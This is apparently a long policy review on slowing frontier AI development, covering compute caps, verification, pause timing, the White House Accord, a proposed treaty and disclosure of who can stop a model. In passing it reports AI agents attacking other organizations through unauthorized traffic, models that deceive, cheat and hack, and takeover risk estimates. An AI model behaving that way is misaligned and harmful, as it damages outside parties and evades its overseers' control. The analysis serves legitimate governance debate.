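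Labor here includes work by AI models as well as people. If a cap cuts the research share from 64% to 15% and labor stays the same, progress falls to about 52% of its former speed. To make up the difference, labor would have to become about 3.3 times as productive. A much better model might raise productivity that much, but a waiting period would delay its use for research. AI models doing research also need compute, which the cap limits too.

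The formula is only one way to model research, and its exponents are uncertain. Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this version. He argues that AI caused less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while METR puts the share at roughly 80%. He attributes some of AI's apparent effect to extra research compute. If he is right, a cap would slow research more than it would if METR's figure were correct.

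### Whether companies could relabel their research

Leicht calls limits on inputs "fairly easy to game". A company could describe capabilities research as safety work, since a better way to monitor a model may also be a better way to train one. It could also rent chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or buy research from an outside firm that uses the company's own released model.

Waiting periods have the same weakness. Lifland points out that an inspector would have to confirm that none of the company's chips were running a restricted model for research. The company might also use a rival's newest model while its own was waiting. Lifland therefore thinks that nearly every pacing proposal needs a verified account of compute, even if it does not cap compute.

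The AI Futures Project's answer is to define capabilities work broadly, as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 of the company's other projects, chosen at random but weighted toward larger ones. If 10% of the compute for these other projects actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one report and about 95% over five. These odds assume that a reader could recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

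In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full online version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would then be about 16% faster than intended. A cap could still achieve most of the intended slowdown despite that error, but rivals would have to accept that they could not detect smaller amounts of cheating.

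Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have consequences. Companies could first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial disclosures, where misreporting has more serious consequences. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they can be held responsible for mistakes.

### A rate, a start and an end

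Setting a speed limit still means choosing a somewhat arbitrary number, such as a cap of 15% rather than 16%. But the number doesn't have to be right at first, because developers can watch how fast capabilities improve and change it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that governments adjust the limits in this way. A cap that is off by one percentage point changes the speed only slightly, whereas a small error about the danger threshold could mean crossing it.

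However, a company that approaches the threshold slowly will still cross it if it doesn't stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the driver should stop the car. Even six generations of models, each with a full 14-day wait, would add only 12 weeks. The comparison fits a limit that adds so little time, but it is unfair to speed limits in general, because a slower driver has more time to see the edge.

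Lifland distinguishes conditional limits from unconditional ones, which apply whatever the tests find, but even an unconditional limit needs a starting point. His example is a 10% cap on research compute throughout the takeoff, the period of rapid progress once AI can automate much of its own development. Somebody has to decide when the takeoff has begun, and companies could argue about that as they do about any other trigger. A fixed date such as January 2027 avoids the argument only if people agree to it before they know how dangerous the next models are.

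Supporters also disagree on how long a limit should last. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small, though Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, and that the United States would need an agreement with China to make this possible. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a domestic limit as a way to gain time to negotiate.

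China's progress also affects how long a domestic limit could last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a research lead of a few months. Cutting the share of compute spent on research from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If Chinese companies kept spending 64% of theirs on research, American companies together would still have about twice as much research compute. This advantage would be smaller if China pooled its compute while American companies worked separately, an objection Parrack considers. It would disappear if export controls failed.

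## Whether to slow down now or wait for clearer evidence

Even if the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, it still has to choose when to do so. In spring 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just called for a moratorium in Time magazine. Patel worried that stopping then would be crying wolf, because the models were not yet dangerous. He asked whether it would be better to save any public support for a stop until GPT-6.

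Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous and thought GPT-5 probably wouldn't end the world either. But nobody could tell what the next model would be able to do, and people seemed willing to listen at the time. Waiting would also make it harder to stop, because people would come to rely on the newer models. And a limit on compute that started later would leave less time before the danger, because better methods get more capability from the same compute.

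Suppose models become dangerous at 81 times the effective compute of today's best, and each year better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve. If developers freeze their compute today, they have four years before models become dangerous, but if they first let effective compute grow ninefold, they have only two years from the freeze.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same month that four chief executives backed a slowdown. Patel's suggestion looks better than it might have, because the world had survived the wait and slowing down now had much more support from powerful people. But surviving the wait for GPT-6 is weak evidence that it would be safe to wait for GPT-7.

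### What a false alarm costs

In *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker says it is still too early to slow down AI development. Decker thinks OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 now looks silly, and expects a pause at Claude Fable 5.2 to look just as silly once GPT-8 is out. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, because an AI that wanted to survive would still need people while there are too few robots to replace them. Each new model has also needed much more compute than the last, which Decker takes to rule out a sudden leap.

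The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says its views are independent. The point about robots is reasonable, but it applies only to an AI that cares about its own survival. Decker concedes that hackers using AI might convince the great powers that they were at war, or that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, but thinks neither is likely.

A necessary pause can also look like a false alarm. If developers stop in time, no catastrophe happens, and the public sees what it would have seen if there had been no danger. Supporters would need other evidence that the pause was justified, such as a serious fault that researchers had found in a model a company was about to use.

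Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks it is too early to pause. He discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel headed the episode with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about a software-only singularity, in which recursive self-improvement greatly speeds up AI progress without any extra chips, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, there is about an 80% chance that a pause in 2027 would come when no such explosion was due before 2029.

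It is unclear whether a false alarm would use up political support. The 2023 open letter did not lead to a pause, and nothing terrible followed, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement drew more than four times as many signatures. So an unsuccessful call for a pause didn't stop people from supporting a later one. An actual pause would be a much harder test of their support, because people would lose money and go without better products.

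Waiting can also make the time gained by a slowdown more useful, as Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 implies. He compared studying alignment in the models of the time to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

That is a good argument against the 2023 pause, but it can't be used to decide when to stop waiting. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, and still more from the models of the year after. At some point the extra danger outweighs the extra insight. Amodei thinks models have reached that point now that they can deceive, cheat and hack, while Erdil would wait longer.

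### What waiting could take away

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute answers the objection "Why not wait and pause later?" by saying that nobody can reliably predict when models will gain dangerous capabilities, so a limit should be low enough to allow for surprises.

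Scher and colleagues also think governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Until then, governments only need to control training, which takes thousands of specialized chips. Afterwards, they would also have to control what people do with the finished model, which would require much more intrusive checks. The halt also has to come before anyone trains a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because such a model could find training methods that need fewer chips. While governments wait, more chips spread around the world, and some governments may start building secret data centers, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not yet exist on a large scale in 2025. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, so waiting may already have made a halt harder to enforce.

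Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, is more worried about theft. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke for himself in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He estimates a roughly one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed.

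Christiano expects that people will need to slow down during an intelligence explosion, but that slowing down then would require large sacrifices. A company might build a very powerful model and decide not to use it until it was safe. If a spy stole the model, or the method for making it, the company could no longer slow AI development by waiting. If the chance of theft were 5% each month, the chance of a theft within a year would be 46%.

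Patel reports that Christiano therefore wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. A pause now would also leave less for a thief to take, but it would not solve alignment. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI models will help find a solution. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the recommendation as a pause until both security and alignment are ready, which could last much longer.

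Kokotajlo thinks that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. He considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up greatly after that. If he is right, a government that takes a year to pass a law would need to start now.

### Whether a promise to stop later means anything

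A company could carry on for now and promise to stop later, but Westover argued for making a real sacrifice today because promises are too easy to make. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to a company that doesn't intend to stop, because its rivals relax, and 50 to a company that would stop, because a joint slowdown might follow. If a promise requires no sacrifice, both companies will make one, and their rivals will learn nothing from it. If a company loses 10 by pausing, then pausing is worthwhile only for the company that would stop. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is also a sacrifice, but it is small enough that an insincere company might accept it too.

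Lifland wants the United States to use a pause to seek a joint slowdown with China. American developers would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show that they were serious, while the government tried to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the Americans would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

A single company could also pause alone. The writer Scott Alexander argued against expecting companies to do this, and thought it was easier to get them to agree to stop if others did. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disagrees that such a conditional promise is always easier to get. To keep it, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. Irving would rather have one company pause on its own terms,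 move its capabilities researchers to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody followed.

Decker objects that careful companies need a lead so that monitoring and delays don't put them behind, and that they would lose this lead by pausing. Irving's plan limits this loss but doesn't eliminate it. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a three-month trial would use up about half the lead. Nobody currently has evidence of whether rivals will follow, and the trial would provide some.

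### The costs of slowing at all

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three things developers need: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when the first two fall behind. He thinks many opponents of restraint overlook that, if they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down and still refuse to do so, their "plan is to die" in that situation.

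But restraint has several drawbacks, which Carlsmith takes seriously. People would wait longer for AI's benefits. An international agreement may concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. A badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and unused progress could build up and then arrive too suddenly for society to adapt.

The most immediate harm from slowing down is that people would die whom AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive, and that is the most it could be. By that count, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of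 human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse, and counting years of life instead of lives could raise or lower the threshold.

A long halt would also need enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a halt would need depends on how long it lasts and whether training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues take the historical rate of improvement to be threefold a year. After ten years at that rate, two chips could train a model that now takes 100,000. Inspecting large data centers would then no longer be enough, and inspectors could hardly watch every pair of chips.

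Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training, which would require its own surveillance, including interviews with researchers. They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Carlsmith also worries that under an international halt, it would be hard to let safety work continue, and to approve new models later, without sharing trade secrets between countries. A short domestic slowdown would avoid much of this, since auditors would only have to visit a few companies.

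Giving up the lead matters most to people who expect a hostile state to keep developing AI. That concern is one reason Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" while asking for a slowdown. He also thinks that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Some opponents of slowing down think the worst outcome is a pause that never ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone now alive would eventually die anyway. The essay attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and says investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. On this view, a pause would frighten investors away, leaving only the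 slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

Decker expects a pause to become permanent for a different reason. Nobody will ever be able to prove that a model is not secretly plotting, so a pause that lasts until alignment is certain cannot end. This is a fair objection to a pause that requires certainty, but Christiano's demand for better security is easier to meet, and even the proposed treaty would require only a good track record in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work.

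*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues there is a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban, citing bans involving human genomes that may never be lifted.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear bizarre. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that most badly designed rules would simply slow AI down more than intended.

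Grace is probably right that people wouldn't forget about AI, but they could still be slow to bring it back. The ban on strep A vaccine trials, for example, lasted about thirty years, though it wasn't permanent. A slowdown that moves compute from research to customers should also be less likely to frighten investors than a complete halt, since the companies would still have plenty to sell.

The worse a permanent pause would be, the more the risk of one matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction without a pause and a 10% chance after one, leaving aside any harm from the delay.

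| How bad never building it would be | Highest acceptable chance that the pause is permanent |
|---|---|
| As bad as extinction | 11% |
| Half as bad | 25% |
| A quarter as bad | 67% |
| A tenth as bad | Any |

If a permanent pause is only a tenth as bad as extinction, pausing is worthwhile even if the pause is certain to be permanent. If the two are about equally bad, as wolajacy thinks, pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of it becoming permanent is no more than 11%.

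### Which beliefs lead to which answer

Erdil puts the chance of rapid self-improvement before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. The right choice also depends on what a pause would achieve and whether it could be reversed. To see how these beliefs combine, suppose that rapid self-improvement would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if nobody paused. Irving (2026) gives about the same chance for smarter-than-human AI in general in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

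A one-year pause might cut the chance of extinction by half, or by only a tenth. It might have a 1% or a 10% chance of becoming permanent, which is treated here as being as bad as extinction. The delay itself is treated as being as bad as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. The alternative is to pause only once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. This avoids the harms of pausing if that never happens, but it works only if people notice in time and can still stop.

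| What a pause would do | 20% chance of rapid self-improvement | 50% chance of rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk, with a 1% chance of being permanent | Pause now, unless a later stop is at least 70% likely to work | Pause now, unless a later stop is at least 93% likely to work |
| Halve the risk, with a 10% chance of being permanent | Wait | Pause now, unless a later stop is at least 36% likely to work |
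| Cut the risk by a tenth, with a 1% chance of being permanent | Wait | Pause now, unless a later stop is at least 53% likely to work |
| Cut the risk by a tenth, with a 10% chance of being permanent | Don't pause | Don't pause |

In the top left case, the risk without a pause is 20% of 50%, or 10%. Pausing now reduces the total loss to 6.7 points, including the delay and the chance that the pause is permanent. If we wait, the loss is 10 points if the later stop fails and 5.3 if it works, so the two choices are equally good when the later stop has a 70% chance of working.

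The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo can change the answer from waiting to pausing now in the two middle rows, but it makes no difference in the bottom row. In the top row, even someone who shares Erdil's 20% estimate should pause now unless they are fairly confident they can stop later. Patel says the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one calls for a serious plan.

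The table assumes that a later pause, if it happens, would do as much good as an earlier one. It might do more because researchers would have better models to study, as Amodei argued about 2023, or less because there would be more for a thief to steal, as Christiano fears.

The result also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well future AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. If rapid self-improvement had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, pausing would still be better than carrying on in just one of the eight combinations, and by less than one percentage point. That combination, the most favorable to pausing, assumes a 50% chance of rapid self-improvement and a useful pause that is easy to reverse.

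Carlsmith is most confident about what he calls building the brakes, which means making it possible to slow down if stronger evidence shows the need. People who would wait need this ability even more than people who would pause now, because waiting relies on a later stop that works, and nobody today could be 70% sure that it would.

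## What companies and governments have proposed and agreed

Anyone who wants to be able to slow AI development later has to settle in advance what would start a slowdown, who would decide, who would check compliance, and what would end it. By December 2026, AI companies and the US government had worked mostly on compliance checks, and no agreement between them required any company to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

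In an earlier essay, Amodei dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if companies in democracies stopped. The September 2026 plan begins with a step a company can take alone and leaves authoritarian countries until last, although Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

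In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance.

Amodei wants evaluators because without them no company could tell whether its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down. Their presence alone would not slow anything. He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

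*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in more detail. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor whose decision it dislikes. The supervisor can go from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows these steps in advance. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. METR has some of a bank supervisor's independence, since it took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed. But Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

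Having the power to stop a company is not enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Support, and its limits

The executives who backed Amodei supported different things. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. They also cite Jensen Huang's view that companies should improve their engineering and let independent evaluators question them, without slowing down. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of its AI chips to these and similar developers.

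President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the plan since then. Their silence mattered because the second step needs the government's help.

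In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

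The companies have also made commitments to their suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed deals for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. Leaving chips idle would be expensive for a company with such commitments, but if it cut back on research, it could use them to serve customers.

The state lawmakers who called for an immediate pacing framework on September 4 also said when it should end. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly, they asked the companies to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. No single scale measures both kinds of progress, so the companies could disagree about whether that had happened.

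### What competition law allows

US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or hold back better products, because such agreements harm their customers. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks much like one of these, even if the companies make it for safety. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

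In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust laws a ruse, and propose a way to hold safety talks in the meantime. There is reason for suspicion, because companies that are allowed to discuss when to release their next models could also use the discussion to keep prices up or disadvantage a smaller rival.

Much of what people have proposed needs no exemption from competition law. A company can slow down on its own, give evaluators access, or publish its test results. Companies can probably also compare safety methods, as long as they don't bargain over products. The legal problem arises when they promise one another to hold back. If a law required all of them to slow down, they would be following the law rather than making a deal, and it would also bind companies that oppose a coordinated slowdown, such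 as Meta. Competition law is therefore mainly an obstacle to companies that want to slow down together without the government, which was their position in September after Trump had rejected the idea.

Amodei's proposed law would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not sufficient. A company cannot compensate anyone after a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a weak reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

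### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
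2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord does not oblige a company to slow down in response to any test result, capability level or incident. The closest it comes is requiring companies to fix problems that the controls uncover. A company could do that by withholding a model, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could also patch the model and carry on. That probably explains how Zuckerberg could sign despite opposing a coordinated slowdown.

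The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

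The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced some after the companies met with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has to do.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
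| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised. But a company only has to hire its auditor by December 31, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could also meet every deadline in the table while doubling the speed of its research.

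The companies also choose their own auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which was paying Andersen millions, and that both firms collapsed. An auditor of AI models would be similarly tempted to keep a large client happy.

### What the government can do to a single model

The US government has a center for testing AI, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. If the center found a model dangerous, its staff could be telling an administration that had already rejected slowing down.

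The government's testing is voluntary as well. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order to promote AI innovation, reduce regulation and protect computer systems against attack, in collaboration with companies, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The White House reviewed the resulting test framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). They can keep developing their next models during that time.

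This framework includes a threshold, but the government has classified it. Secrecy may be sensible if the threshold describes how a model could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents a Chinese company, or an American one outside the program, from holding others to the threshold.

Existing export controls also let the government cut off access to a model quickly. Fortune reported that Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks to comply with them. But export controls govern who may have a technology, and they give officials no obvious way to decide that a model is too dangerous for anyone to have. Withdrawing a finished model also doesn't prevent the company from training a better one.

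### Agreement with China

The United States and China have taken a small step together by moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced the plan in September in connection with a Chinese state visit, and Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But it can't help until somebody discovers the incident, and OpenAI needed about a week after the peak of the Hugging Face attack to learn that the attackers were its own agents. The hotline also doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development.

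Amodei wants the United States to seek more cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He considers more ambitious global agreements unlikely. Seeking cooperation and keeping the controls are in some tension. The controls preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without being overtaken, but a country held back by them has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

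The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would give up that lead. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra safety duties and a hundredth of the American one.

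The proposed treaty sets a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People might lose everything if the limit were too high, but only some useful models if it were too low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit, so the treaty would ban repeating that run even though it evidently did no catastrophic harm. People could keep using models that already existed.

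The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and almost five years to reach the level that is banned. A small laboratory could do a lot of work without permission, but it could not secretly train a large model in a reasonable time.

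Without the treaty's restrictions on research, better methods would soon weaken these limits. If methods improved threefold a year, a permitted training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months.

A council of the United States and China would run the agreement and could admit other powerful countries. The two countries would also each gather their own intelligence rather than rely on each other's word. Inspectors would first have to tell whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China signed a treaty, someone else would catch up within a couple of years.

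Enemies have agreed to inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But both governments already feared the missiles, and AI chips have many other uses.

The treaty clearly answers the questions that the accord leaves open. The halt would start when the treaty took effect, without requiring evidence about any particular model, and end when people could develop superintelligence safely, possibly decades later. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for the treaty yet, and suggest building up to it in stages. The main problem is that a government would have to believe in the danger strongly enough to give up its lead, and the American president had called pacing, a much milder idea, a conspiracy.

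### Starting with who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues start with a much smaller request, that each company disclose who can stop it. They do not ask any company to slow down first. Microsoft and Anthropic have rules that their models must never resist being shut down, but those rules don't settle which person may shut a model down or who is responsible if nobody does.

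Under the proposal, companies would answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop the training or use of a model, and who is accountable for the decision to go ahead? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that the company has used or tested, although a company that has never stopped anything can say so.

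For important decisions, the company would keep a record of who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, and who decided. The public would see a summary, while a supervisor would keep the evidence and the objectors' names so that junior staff could object without being punished. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models attacked other organizations. Such a record would have shown which executive overruled the warnings.

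The company would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. The gap between the two times would show whether unanswered questions about one model were piling up while the company built the next, though it would not measure danger. Before starting, the company would announce which checks had to be complete before the next important step.

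Suppose four models take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months to build, and one team needs two months to check each. OpenAI took roughly that long to understand the significance of the unauthorized traffic its engineers first saw in May. The table shows the month each model is ready and the month the team finishes checking it.

| Model | Ready, no rule | Checked, no rule | Ready, if the previous check must finish first | Checked, if the previous check must finish first |
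|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Third | 10.5 | 13 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 15 | 17.25 | 19.25 |

Without a rule, the company finishes its fourth model when the team has barely begun to check the third. If the company has to wait for each check, it finishes the fourth model six months later. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working on better methods while they waited. Still, a rule about checking can limit the speed of development without anyone having to say what speed is safe.

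### Whether disclosure leaves the speed as it was

A company could publish all of this and still develop AI as fast as before. It could announce a rule so lenient that it never had to wait, or break a strict rule and explain why. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that disclosure is only a first step. They expect every company to express support, many to publish answers that nobody can check, and investors to conclude that the problem is under control. Sacks had already responded to the accord in much the same way.

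Disclosure might even speed things up. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks will adopt AI faster if they can show who checked it and who is responsible for it. A doctor's office might feel safer about using a new model for its notes, and the developer would earn more money to spend on the next one. (Three of the four people behind the proposal work on tools for this kind of decision review.)

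The best argument for starting with disclosure is that a company loses little by it and needs nobody's agreement. Any later slowdown would also need evaluators who can see inside the companies, and it is better to find out whether they can do their job before a lot depends on it. This is a good reason to disclose, but disclosure is not a substitute for a limit, and the argument gets weaker the less likely a limit is to follow.

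Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor, established first by contract and later by law, who could halt large training runs, releases of very capable models, or the use of agents outside a sandbox. Companies would pay for the supervisor through a common fund. The supervisor's powers would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, because a company that signed alone would fall behind.

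The number of signatures the contract requires strongly affects whether developers will sign. In the earlier example of five developers with an unknown danger threshold, each loses 100 if nobody holds back and 30 if everyone does. If the contract requires all five signatures, a developer that refuses to sign loses 100 instead of 30, so each does better to sign. If it requires only four, the last developer does better to stay out and lose 20. However, when all five are required, the fifth developer might not believe the others' threat to give up, because they would lose only 50 each by going ahead without that developer. A law would avoid this bargaining by binding companies that had not signed.

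The table compares the main arrangements. The evaluators and the accord are in place, at least in part, and the rest are proposals.

| Arrangement | What starts a slowdown | Who decides | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | The company | Outside evaluators | – |
| White House Accord | Nothing | The company | An internal team and a hired auditor | – |
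| Disclosure of who can stop | Unfinished checks, under the company's own rule | The company | The company, until there is a supervisor | The checks are finished |
| Contract with a supervisor | The supervisor orders a stop | The supervisor | The supervisor | The stop expires or the company wins an appeal |
| Amodei's law | A much more capable model, or safety that lags behind | Congress sets the rules and an agency can extend the wait | Outside testers and evaluators | The wait is over and safety has caught up |
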